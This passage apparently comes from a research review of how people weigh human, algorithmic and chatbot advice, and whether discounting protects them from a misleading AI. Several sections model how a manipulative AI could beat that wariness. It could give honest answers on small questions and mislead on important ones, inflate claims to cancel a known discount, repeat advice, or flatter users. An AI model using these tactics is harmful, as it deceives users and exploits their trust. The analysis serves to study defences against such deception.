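Giving this AI's advice the weight that its everyday accuracy seems to justify is worse than never consulting it. The usual human discount does much better, nearly as well as the best single weight for all questions. This is probably the most favorable case for discounting as a defense against AI. Even here, discounting does considerably worse than trusting the AI on small matters and being wary on large ones. Users can follow that policy without spotting misleading answers, because they only need to recognize important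 questions, which is often easy.

Discounting advice requires the user to stay wary, which is difficult after a run of good answers to small questions. If an AI misled people on 5% of all questions at random, it would have less than a 5% chance of giving 60 honest answers in a row, so such a run would be good evidence of honesty. But an AI that misleads only on important questions is just as likely to give 60 honest answers about bus times as one that never misleads, so even a longer run can't distinguish the two. The user's own important questions are too few to help much. Someone who asks ten, with a 10% risk of being misled on each, has a 35% chance of getting no bad advice, and may not notice bad advice when they do get it.

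In the simulations, selection over many generations made up for what individuals could not learn in a lifetime. People have had no such history of selection with AI. They may apply to it a wariness that suits human advisers, but Trouche and colleagues argue that trust in a source can override that wariness, and a long run of good answers to small questions is an obvious way to earn trust.

Users can also be wrong about which questions are important. Someone choosing a pension can see that the stakes are high, but choosing a browser extension seems minor, even though an AI or its operator may care a great deal about which one the user installs. A person who is cautious only about large decisions would give advice about the extension a weight of 0.92.

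## Does distrust of extreme advice limit what a bad adviser can do?

Distrust of extreme advice caps the damage only if the distrust grows fast enough as the advice gets more extreme, and in most experiments it doesn't. People tend to give somewhat less weight to advice that is very far from their own estimate than to advice that is moderately far from it. But their estimates still shift by a larger amount, measured in units such as years or calories, so a bigger lie usually does more damage. An adviser who knows how people react can also work around the distrust, and one who always agrees with them never triggers it.

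People who discount all advice by the same percentage move the same share of the way toward a lie, however large it is. They could in principle do better by giving advice less weight the further it is from their initial answer.

### Evidence that people discount distant advice

Yaniv used the dates of historical events to test whether people give less weight to advice that is further from their own answer. After 48 students answered 24 questions, a computer chose advice for each question from 120 answers that other people had given earlier. The advice differed from the student's own answer by an average of 24 years in the "near" condition, 50 in the "intermediate" condition and 94 in the "far" condition. Students who knew more history gave the advice weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17 as the distance grew. Students who knew less gave it weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49, with no clear decline.

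He expected a decline because of older research on persuasion. In 1966 Bochner and Insko gave people a message recommending a number of hours of sleep a night, from eight down to none. As the recommendation became more extreme, people closed a smaller share of the gap between their own view and the message. One explanation, from social judgment theory, is that people dismiss messages that fall outside a "latitude of acceptance" around their own view.

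In the later study where half of the advice pointed away from the truth, weights fell with distance in both groups, but only by eight points between the nearest advice and the furthest. The more knowledgeable participants discounted distant advice somewhat more when it was bad, giving it a weight of 0.27 when it pointed toward the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. The less knowledgeable gave distant advice a weight of 0.29 when it pointed toward the truth and 0.34 when it pointed away. Their pattern was erratic, so the reversal may be noise, but there is no sign that distrusting distant advice protected these participants, who are also the people who most need advice.

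With several advisers, people can drop an extreme opinion altogether. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) showed 170 students two, four or eight other people's answers to questions about dates. When the students saw four or eight opinions, the simple rule that best matched their final answers was to drop the one or two opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. Yaniv and Milyavsky call this egocentric trimming. The students would have been more accurate if they had taken the median or dropped the opinions furthest from the consensus.

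Egocentric trimming, which drops the answers furthest from a person's own guess, keeps out extreme advisers only for people who are already close to the truth. Suppose someone guesses 1900 for an event of 1856, and four advisers answer 1850, 1855, 1860 and 1905, the last of them a flatterer. Egocentric trimming drops 1850 and 1855, and averaging the other two answers with the person's own guess gives 1888. Other rules get closer in this case. Dropping the highest and lowest of all five answers gives an average of 1872, and the median is 1860.

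In a second experiment, 75 people saw one near and one far opinion on each question, both made up by the computer. Final answers were 20% less accurate than initial ones when both opinions pointed away from the truth, and 15% more accurate when both pointed toward it. Participants relied less on the harmful pairs, giving their own answer a weight of 0.63, compared with 0.54 for the helpful pairs, but this difference was far too small to prevent the loss of accuracy.

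*Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) found a similar tendency in pairs of people who exchanged estimates. Sixty-six Israeli business students estimated figures such as a family's monthly spending on food, and on average moved 30% of the way toward their partner's answer. They were more likely to favor their own answer when the two disagreed more than usual. The researchers attribute this to "naive realism", people's belief that they see the world as it is and that anyone who disagrees must be biased or mistaken.

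They also point out a drawback of discounting distant advice. Two estimates that are far apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of the truth, which is when averaging helps most. The arithmetic supports this. With an equally accurate and honest adviser, ignoring the advice instead of averaging adds a quarter of the squared distance between the estimates to the expected squared error, so doubling the distance quadruples the increase.

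### Six experiments on the full range of distances

These studies could not show in detail how the weight people give advice changes with its distance from their initial estimate. Yaniv sorted distances into three groups, and Minson and colleagues recorded only whether people moved at least halfway. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, varied distance in small steps across six experiments with 344 participants.

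In the first experiment, 27 students estimated the distance in kilometers between 60 pairs of European capitals. They believed that their adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 earlier participants, but a computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own answer by between 5% and 75%. In the second experiment, participants estimated the calories in foods instead. The third used the capitals again, with advice up to 150% above the initial answer, and some participants were told that their adviser had ranked only 78th. In the fourth, presenting distances in a few distinct groups didn't change the results. The fifth used historical dates and a different anonymous adviser for every question, to match Yaniv's method, and the sixth repeated the calorie task with 98 people.

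All six produced a similar curve. People gave very near advice little weight, mostly because they left their answer alone: in the first and fifth experiments they ignored the nearest advice about 80% of the time. Weight then rose steeply, peaked and declined slowly. Schultze and colleagues fitted one curve to the combined data, which is roughly

weight = 0.101 × ln(d) − 0.0016 × d

where d is the advice distance, usually as a percentage of the initial answer. The curve gives a weight of about 0.15 at a distance of 5%, a peak of 0.32 at 64% and 0.27 at 150%.

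The decline after the peak is the part of the curve that could protect people, and it is also the least certain. When the researchers analyzed only advice at distances of 65% or more, the downward trend was not statistically significant in the combined data (p = 0.125), but it was significant in three of the six experiments.

The absolute shift, meaning how far people moved their estimates in kilometers or calories, grew with the distance of the advice in every experiment. In the sixth, it grew more slowly at large distances but never fell. This counts against social judgment theory, which predicts that people move furthest for moderately distant advice and less for anything more extreme. The results better fit a simpler stimulus-response model, in which a larger gap produces a larger shift.

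These experiments did not test very extreme advice. The largest recommendation was two and a half times the participant's own answer, and the computer replaced any figure that would have looked absurd. People may well distrust a claim ten times their own estimate, but an adviser doesn't need to go that far to mislead them.

### When the damage stops growing

If a person's own answer is about right, the damage from bad advice is how far it moves them from that answer. This equals the weight they give the advice times the distance between the advice and their answer. To cap the damage as advice gets more extreme, the weight must fall at least as fast as 1/distance, so it must at least halve each time the distance doubles. If the weight falls more slowly, the damage from a large lie is reduced but not capped.

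Suppose someone correctly values a used car at £10,000 and an adviser gives a higher figure. The table shows how far the person's estimate moves under three patterns of distrust. Each pattern starts with a weight of 0.3 on the advice when the adviser's figure is £1,000 too high.

| How the weight changes | £1,000 too high | £2,000 too high | £4,000 too high | £8,000 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
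| Stays at 0.3 | £300 | £600 | £1,200 | £2,400 |
| Falls by a fifth with each doubling | £300 | £480 | £770 | £1,230 |
| Falls by two thirds with each doubling | £300 | £200 | £130 | £90 |

Only the last pattern makes exaggeration pointless, and the combined curve from Schultze and colleagues is far from it. When the distance grows 2.3-fold, from 64% to 150%, the weight would have to fall from 0.32 to about 0.14 to keep the damage constant. It falls only to 0.27, so the person's answer moves by 40% instead of 20%. If harm grows with the square of the error, as the squared-error measure assumes, the damage quadruples.

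If the curve is extended past the data, the predicted shift peaks at a distance of around 200% and then shrinks. That peak may be an artifact of the formula, since a straight line, which has no peak, fit the shifts best in most of the experiments.

In Yaniv's first test of distance, the knowledgeable students came closest to having a limit on how far advice could move them. Multiplying the average weight they gave advice by its average distance from their own estimates gives shifts of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years for near, intermediate and far advice. The far advice was nearly twice as distant as the intermediate advice but moved them only about two years more. For the less knowledgeable students, the same calculation gives about 11, 27 and 46 years. It seems that knowing a subject can make people hard to move with extreme claims, but this rests on one modest experiment, and in Yaniv's follow-up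 the weight given to advice fell less steeply with distance.

### When it makes sense to distrust distant advice

The averaging benchmark's formula for the best weight doesn't include distance, so a person who knows how accurate they and their adviser are should give advice the same weight whether it is £500 or £5,000 from their own estimate. But people rarely know how accurate their adviser is, and a large disagreement is evidence about that. Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice*, show that it can then be rational to give distant advice less weight, provided the decision-maker knows more about their own competence than about the adviser's.

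Ignoring advice that is far from one's own answer can work quite well when bad advice is far off and honest advice isn't. Suppose again that an adviser is as accurate as the decision-maker, except that one answer in 19 is off by a further 5 standard deviations. The decision-maker averages their own answer with any advice within 3.5 standard deviations of it and ignores the rest. Unlike a flat discount, this rule is selective, rejecting about 86% of the bad advice and only 1% of the good. It reduces the mean squared error to 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the best flat discount and 0.53 for someone who recognizes every bad answer.

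But people don't follow a sharp rule, and the rule suits an adviser of roughly their own ability. It works less well for an AI that is much more accurate than its user. If an honest AI's typical error is 0.3 of the user's and the two disagree by 3 standard deviations, the best estimate is that the user's error accounts for about 2.75 of the 3. A large disagreement then mainly indicates that the user has made a mistake, and ignoring the advice wastes it when it is most useful. Many users presumably don't know how good they are at the task, so they don't meet Ravazzolo and Røisland's condition either.

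### Distant advice from algorithms

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou tested the effect of distance with professionals and a real algorithm. They gave 157 UK general practitioners (GPs) 20 descriptions each of hypothetical patients whose symptoms might indicate bowel cancer. For each description, the GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could revise their own.

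The GPs gave the algorithm a mean weight of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.59). Their initial estimates differed from the algorithm's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and they moved an average of 10.2 points toward it. As in other experiments, many responses were all-or-nothing despite the moderate average. The GPs ignored the algorithm in 29% of cases, adopted its figure exactly in 27%, and landed near the middle in only 12%.

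Disagreement made little difference to how much the GPs trusted the algorithm. In the fitted model, each extra point of disagreement moved them 0.78 points toward its advice when the gap was small and about 0.6 points when the gap was 50. The predicted movement would not start to shrink until the gap reached nearly 200 points, on a scale that ends at 100. Half of the GPs had read a description of how the algorithm worked and how accurate it was, but this had no detectable effect on how far they moved.

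This differs from what doctors report about themselves. In an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues, experienced GPs said they ignored a cancer-risk algorithm when it conflicted with their judgment. People's accounts of how they would handle a strange recommendation are probably a poor guide to what they do.

All the advice from QCancer was good, and Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight for it was close to 1, so the GPs' openness to it improved their estimates. The same openness would make them vulnerable if a faulty or altered calculator gave a figure 40 points too low. These GPs may also have been unusually receptive, because they knew before volunteering that the study was about algorithms.

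Ordinary users show much the same pattern. Kagawa, Honda and Nosato (2024), in *Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval*, asked 100 people in Japan to forecast New York subway ridership and gave them ranges that supposedly came from an AI. Participants gave the advice the most weight when the nearest edge of the range was about 18% away from their own forecast. Beyond that distance they gave it less weight, but the absolute amount by which they moved their forecasts tended to keep growing.

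In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants made a ranking, saw an AI's ranking and could then change their own. The further their first ranking was from the AI's, the less they thought its advice was right (a correlation of −0.23), but the more they moved toward it (0.40). Part of the second correlation is mechanical, because someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move closer. Even so, the result shows that people can doubt a recommendation and still move toward it, so a survey question about trust alone would have made participants seem more guarded than they were.

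### An adviser that adapts

The advisers in nearly all these experiments did not take into account how people would react. A manipulative AI could, and simple models of discounting suggest several ways it might overcome people's caution. The evidence that these methods work on people is uneven.

An adviser can cancel a fixed discount by exaggerating. If it knows someone will give its advice a weight w, it can move them by the amount it wants by recommending a change 1/w times as large. The savings customer who expects a 5% return and gives the advice 30% weight would end up believing 9% if the assistant claimed 18.3%, because 30% of the 13.3-point gap is 4 points. A claim that high might make the customer suspicious, and giving it less weight would reduce the shift. On the combined curve from Schultze and colleagues, moving someone's estimate by 20% takes advice about 64% away, moving it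 by 30% takes about 97%, and moving it by 40% takes about 150%. Over that range, exaggeration gets less efficient, but more of it still moves the estimate further.

A sharp cut-off blocks exaggerated advice, but an adviser who knows the cut-off can stay just inside it. Suppose a person averages their initial answer with any advice within 3.5 standard deviations of it and ignores the rest. An AI that knows this rule and has seen the initial answer can give advice 3.4 standard deviations away and move the person by 1.7. A careless liar whose advice is 5 away would not move them at all, but would move someone who gives all advice a weight of 0.3 by 1.5. The sharp rule is therefore much better than the flat weight against errors that aren't chosen to exploit it, and slightly worse against an adviser who knows the rule.

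*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes close to testing this kind of calculation, though with a benign aim. It considers a company whose employees consult both the company's AI and a personal one that makes errors. The company's AI can offset those errors by shifting its own recommendation in the opposite direction, so that the average of the two is correct. For instance, if the true figure is 100 and the personal AI gives 110, the company's AI gives 90. The experiment's results leaned in favor of this policy but were too imprecise to show whether it helped.

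People also give weight to their own first answer. An employee who started at 120 and weighted all three figures equally would end at about 107. That is still wrong, but closer to the right figure than the 110 they would have reached if the company's AI had honestly given 100. To offset these habits, an adviser therefore has to know both people's starting point and their weights. Chatbot users often type their starting point into the conversation.

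Kagawa and colleagues adjusted how each piece of advice appeared according to its distance from the person's initial answer, so that people would ignore it less often. They had found that labeling the source as AI, railway specialists or laypeople mainly changed how often people ignored the advice, and had little effect on how far they moved when they used it. In an experiment with another 100 people, the adjustment removed the differences between sources. Every advised range was centered on the correct answer, so the method helped people here. But the method doesn't depend on the advice being true, and the researchers propose it as a module for AI systems in general.

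An adviser can also get around a discount by repeating the advice. Suppose someone moves 30% of the way toward the same advice each time they hear it, and treats the result as their own opinion the next time. They will have closed 51% of the gap after two rounds, 66% after three and 83% after five. With the average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues report, three rounds would close 77%. An adviser can also avoid the penalty on extreme claims by making a series of smaller ones. On the combined curve, one message 150% above a person's estimate raises it by about 40%, while two messages, each 64% above the person's current estimate, raise it by about 45%.

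This argument's weak point is its assumption that people start afresh each time they get advice. Someone who remembers hearing the same claim from the same assistant yesterday has learned nothing new and has no reason to move again. People gave others' opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two of them or eight, which suggests that advice doesn't simply add up when it arrives all at once. But about three quarters of the participants in the experiment with swapped labels didn't notice that an answer presented as theirs was someone else's. People who lose track of their original opinion that easily could drift a long way over weeks without noticing. Most judge-adviser experiments give one round of advice per question, so they provide little evidence about the effect of repeated advice.

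Earlier advice also affects how much people discount extreme advice. In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, when three pieces of advice had been close to a participant's own estimate and a fourth was far from it, most participants gave the fourth almost no weight (0.02). Those who reported more psychotic-like experiences, which are milder forms of symptoms such as unusual beliefs, gave it 0.18. The weight of 0.02 is about as close as any of these experiments comes to a real cap on a bad adviser's influence. But this protection depends on the earlier advice being right. If the first three pieces were mistaken or came from a flatterer, the same reaction would lead people to ignore the one honest adviser.

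### An adviser that agrees

As with the bathroom estimate, discounting can't protect people from advice that matches what they already think, and such advice can make them surer of a mistake. In the first experiment by Schultze and colleagues, advice only 5% away from a person's own estimate raised confidence by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, according to the fitted model. The gain shrank as the distance grew and disappeared by about 35 to 40%. The GPs reacted similarly. The ranges they gave around their risk estimates narrowed from 18.5 points to 16.0 on average after they saw the algorithm's figure, and narrowed most where it agreed with them.

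Schultze and colleagues caution that agreement justifies extra confidence only when two people reach similar answers independently and neither is badly biased. In their own experiments the advice wasn't independent, because a computer generated it by adding or subtracting a percentage from the answer the participant had just typed. Its agreement was therefore no evidence that the answer was right, but people still became more confident. In effect the researchers had built a sycophantic adviser, one that tells people what they want to hear. The participants' confidence was understandable, because they believed the advice came from a competent stranger who had never seen their answers. Someone who tells a chatbot what they think before asking for its view has less reason to assume its answer is independent, but may make the same mistake.

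An adviser can also share a person's bias without trying to please them. In another study by Minson and colleagues, competitive ballroom dancers and their long-term partners estimated their own performance scores. Both partners tended to overestimate, and exchanging estimates didn't make them more accurate. If training led an AI to make the same errors as its users, its advice wouldn't make them more accurate either.

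Recognizing flattery may not protect people much. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or after no advice. People rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. These are averages, so the people who noticed the flattery may not be the ones who trusted the chatbot most. But if flattery strongly undermined trust, participants should have trusted the chatbots less than the human advisers.

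Average donations were about the same in all three conditions, even though the chatbots gave more facts and more often stated and justified an opinion. This is mildly reassuring about a single conversation. It is weaker evidence about an adviser that pushes steadily in one direction, because advice that raises some people's donations and lowers others' can leave the average unchanged.

The longer-term danger of an agreeable AI is that it might make people less receptive to later advice. The GPs who were surest of their initial estimates changed them least after seeing the algorithm's. If agreement makes people surer, and surer people take less advice, then a user whose assistant has endorsed a bad investment should discount an honest accountant's warning more heavily, which would make the mistake harder to correct. Maier and colleagues did not test this, and the experiments on distance measured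 the two effects separately.

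## Do people discount AI advice as much as human advice?

People also discount advice from algorithms, though usually a little less than the same advice from another person, provided they haven't seen the algorithm make mistakes. When the answer is a number, they mostly move between a third and a half of the way toward the algorithm's figure. It is harder to measure how much people discount a chatbot's advice in conversation. In a large British trial, about three quarters of people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice, but the trial could not show how many would have done the same anyway.

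### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

For decades psychologists assumed that people distrust algorithms. The idea goes back to 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than experts did. The experts were skeptical, and stories about their skepticism became accepted wisdom long before anyone tested the idea.

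*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the phenomenon its name. In the first of its five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Three groups began with 15 practice cases. One group saw how accurate their own forecasts were, another saw how accurate the model's were, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result.

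Choosing the model was the better bet in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast students' success, and 90 to 97% larger in two studies where they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Among those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model beat the human forecaster, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. (In one of the airline studies, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model win.)

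People lost more confidence in the model than in themselves after seeing results. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched the model perform. People's confidence in their own forecasts fell from 2.70 to 2.47 after they saw their own results, but that drop could be due to chance.

This reaction would offer some protection from an AI that makes visible mistakes, but it can also lead people to reject a good adviser. Many participants gave up the more accurate of their two options after seeing it make errors, as any forecaster does.

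Dietvorst and colleagues recorded which forecaster people chose. This is a less precise measure than the weight of advice, because someone who would move 45% of the way toward the model's forecast may still choose their own when they can't combine the two. A forced choice can therefore make mild discounting look like complete rejection.

In 2009, Önkal and colleagues found that people gave more weight to forecasts from experts than to forecasts from algorithms, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst's group. But Bailey and colleagues found that people give extra weight to any adviser who sounds expert, so the result may reflect respect for experts as much as distrust of algorithms. To separate the two, researchers need to give people the same advice and change only its label.

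### The same advice with a different label

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested in six experiments whether people discount advice from an algorithm as much as advice from other people. The advice was an average of other people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it to either source. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds attributed to one of the two sources, and guessed again. Other participants predicted where songs would rank in the charts, or how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date.

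| Task | Participants | Weight when labeled human | Weight when labeled algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's weight, first experiment | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Man's weight, repeated with students | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave advice 12 to 16 points more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Their confidence in their answers also rose more. In the first experiment, those who thought an algorithm had advised them raised their stated chance of being within ten pounds of the right answer from 71% to 80%, while those who thought people had advised them went from 71% to 75%. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm 14 points less weight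 than humans, but people gave it about 12 points more.

Even so, the algorithm never got more than half the weight, although its advice was almost exactly right in the two weight-guessing experiments. Under the formula for the best weight, 0.45 is right for an adviser whose error variance is 1.2 times one's own, so participants in the first experiment acted as if the algorithm were slightly less accurate than themselves and other people were much less accurate.

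In a follow-up with 671 people, the advice also differed. The human estimate came from one person picked at random out of 314, and the algorithm's estimate drew on all 314. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. Advice from someone as accurate as oneself deserves a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 people deserves nearly 1, so the shortfall was 0.26 for the person and 0.66 for the algorithm. (The paper's discussion mistakenly reports these shortfalls as the weights.) People can thus give an algorithm more weight than a person and still discount it more, relative to what it deserves.

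In one study, US national security professionals gave advice no more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues asked 70 of these professionals and 301 people online to do the weight-guessing task and make three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyberattack, and when Britain would start the process of leaving the EU. The professionals gave all advice little weight, below the usual 0.3. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the online participants.

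Three forecasts are weak evidence that the professionals' caution was a mistake in general. The advice put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and the sanctions came just before the deadline, so ignoring the advice on that question may well have helped. With a different mix of questions, the professionals might have done better. Experts also don't always resist algorithms. The British GPs who used the cancer-risk calculator gave it a weight of 0.54. They knew what the tool was for, whereas the national security professionals saw an unexplained number from an unnamed algorithm.

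### What reconciles aversion and appreciation

The findings of Dietvorst and Logg conflict less than the terms "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" suggest. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm had been. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's studies who hadn't seen the model perform preferred it or were indifferent. People seem to trust an algorithm fairly well at first and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes.

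People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. Logg and colleagues used the airline task without its practice stage and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. People were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but they thought more highly of themselves than of a stranger. Some apparent algorithm aversion is therefore ordinary egocentric discounting, which would appear with any adviser.

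People also rely more on algorithms when a task is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three online experiments in which 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The advice was labeled as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people, and in the first two experiments it was always correct. In the first, participants gave the algorithm's advice about 11 points more weight than the people's, and the gap was nearly 4 points wider on hard photographs. In the second, participants received advice from both sources and gave the algorithm's more weight only on hard photographs.

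The third experiment bears more directly on bad advisers, because half of the advice was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice about 11 points less weight than correct advice when it came from the crowd, and a little over 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. Bogert and colleagues describe this as a harsher penalty for algorithms, and people did separate good advice from bad slightly better when it came from the algorithm. But they gave the algorithm more weight to begin with, so judging by the coefficients the paper reports, its bad advice still got a few points more weight than equally bad advice from the crowd. Both reductions are also modest for advice that was off by 100%.

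Another possible explanation is that some studies ask people to act on advice and others ask them only to judge it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates the two. People rated AI and human advice about equally when they only evaluated it, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. This preference was weaker when the matter had little to do with them personally. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it.

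If that holds up, ratings will tend to overstate how readily people act on AI advice. It can't be the whole explanation, because Logg's participants still favored the algorithm when they had to revise their own answers, some of them for prizes. The type of decision probably matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for advice tailored to the individual. By that account, people should prefer AI for estimating a stranger's weight but not for advice on a health plan. Logg's result for romantic attraction is harder to explain this way, since one might expect people to want a human's feel for personalities.

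On average, consumers respond slightly less favorably to AI than to humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a mean difference of 0.21 standard deviations in favor of humans. This means a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favorable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time. Logg's first experiment found an effect twice as large in the opposite direction. *Not all AI is created equal* also describes resistance to AI as quick to change and often an artifact of how researchers study it, so the average is a poor guide to how people will treat any particular system.

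### When the estimate comes from a chatbot

Fu and Hanaki's *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers* (2024, revised February 2026) used the judge-adviser design with a language model as the adviser. In the main experiment, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. They then saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student and could revise their own. Their pay depended on their accuracy.

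The students relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers, even though its advice was only slightly more accurate. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 100%, ChatGPT's advice averaged 72.1% and the students' advice to each other averaged 71.9%. Answering "50" every time would have scored 60.3%. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.4% in the group that ChatGPT advised and from 71.3% to 72.7% in the group that peers advised. These gains are small, but there wasn't much to gain from advisers barely more accurate than the students themselves.

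Fu and Hanaki also looked separately at whether students used the advice and how far they moved toward it. When the advice was further from a student's own estimate, the student was more likely to use it but moved a smaller share of the way. Earlier experiments on advice distance found a similar pattern.

In an additional experiment that included advice from linguists, students relied on the linguists more than on their peers. They gave the linguists' advice less weight than ChatGPT's had received in the main experiment, but more than ChatGPT's received in the additional one. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI changed between the sessions. The main experiment's sessions took place in November 2023 and October 2024, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so the students' trust in it is only weak evidence of how much people trust current models.

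Other results are mixed on whether people give more weight to advice from AI than from their peers. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people were more likely to use advice labeled as coming from an AI. They also cite a 2025 study of numerical estimates by Zheng and colleagues, which found no general tendency to rely on AI more than on other people. So we evidently can't assume that people will favor AI advice or be especially resistant to it.

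### Following advice after a conversation

The students in Osaka saw only a number from ChatGPT and could not ask it anything. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied something closer to ordinary use. They had 2,302 people, a representative sample of the UK, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

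The 75.6% can't be compared directly with the average weight of 0.39. The weight measures how far people move from an answer they already hold, whereas the trial asked people whether they had followed the advice, and someone who took up one easy suggestion out of several could truthfully say yes. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies, so much of the 75.6% may reflect how readily people report following any suggestion. People may also misremember, or give the answer they think researchers want. Because no one in the trial talked to a human adviser, the trial can't show whether people discount a chatbot's advice more or less than a person's.

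The trial is more informative about when people follow a chatbot. The analysis of the AI that misleads only when it matters favored trusting it on small questions and being wary on important ones. Luettgau and colleagues found little sign that people were warier when the stakes were higher. They measured stakes by having a language model rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. They were estimated to be slightly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, but the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

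Luettgau and colleagues interpret this as a failure to match reliance to the stakes. But nearly all of the advice was sound, and following good advice on a serious matter isn't a mistake. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. Still, the trial suggests that people don't become much more guarded just because the stakes are high, and a manipulative AI could exploit that.

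Participants followed the chatbot's advice somewhat more often when it had their personal details (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned whether the chatbot had these details, so the difference is solid evidence of an effect. Other patterns are only correlations. People more often followed advice that surprised them, and in an exploratory analysis, flattery was associated with following advice more often, although the overall measure of sycophancy was not. After two to three weeks, participants who had discussed a personal issue felt no better than those who had chatted about hobbies.

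The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues included human advisers and recorded a real-money decision rather than a memory of one. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 after no conversation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The evidence for no effect is moderate at best. Compared with no conversation, the margin of error for the chatbot's effect runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment can't rule out that the chatbot reduced donations by a third.

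Participants rated the chatbot about 0.9 standard deviations higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness and for how convincing its advice was, but the human advisers were a weak comparison. They typed about 65 words per conversation, against the chatbot's 525, and over a third of the people they advised thought their adviser was an AI. The main results stayed the same when the researchers excluded those people.

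The chatbot probably moved donations so little because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested a figure to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It never openly challenged what participants were planning or doing, and it endorsed this in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Because the chatbot put so little pressure on participants, the unchanged donations are weak evidence that people can resist a chatbot. They don't show how people would respond to one that pressed them to give everything.

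### What carries over from single numbers to conversation

In both settings, people's opinion of an adviser didn't match how they used its advice. Among people in Dietvorst's studies who were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human. In the donation experiment, people thought much more highly of the chatbot than of human advisers but gave about the same amount whichever advised them. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore weak evidence of how much AI influences people, and could overstate or understate it.

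Algorithm aversion probably carries over less well to conversations with chatbots, because it depends on feedback that these conversations rarely provide. Dietvorst's participants saw 10 or 15 graded forecasts within a few minutes. Somebody who asks a chatbot whether to confront a colleague gets no score afterward, and if the confrontation goes badly, they can't tell whether the advice was wrong or the colleague was difficult. Logg and colleagues make a similar point about financial and political forecasts, whose accuracy may not become clear for years. On questions like these, people's initial trust in an algorithm may persist whether or not the algorithm deserves it.

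Weights of advice also don't transfer directly to chats, since many people open a chat before they have an answer to defend. Having an initial answer seems to matter in conversation too. Maier and colleagues asked participants for a decision before the chat, and it strongly predicted their final decision.

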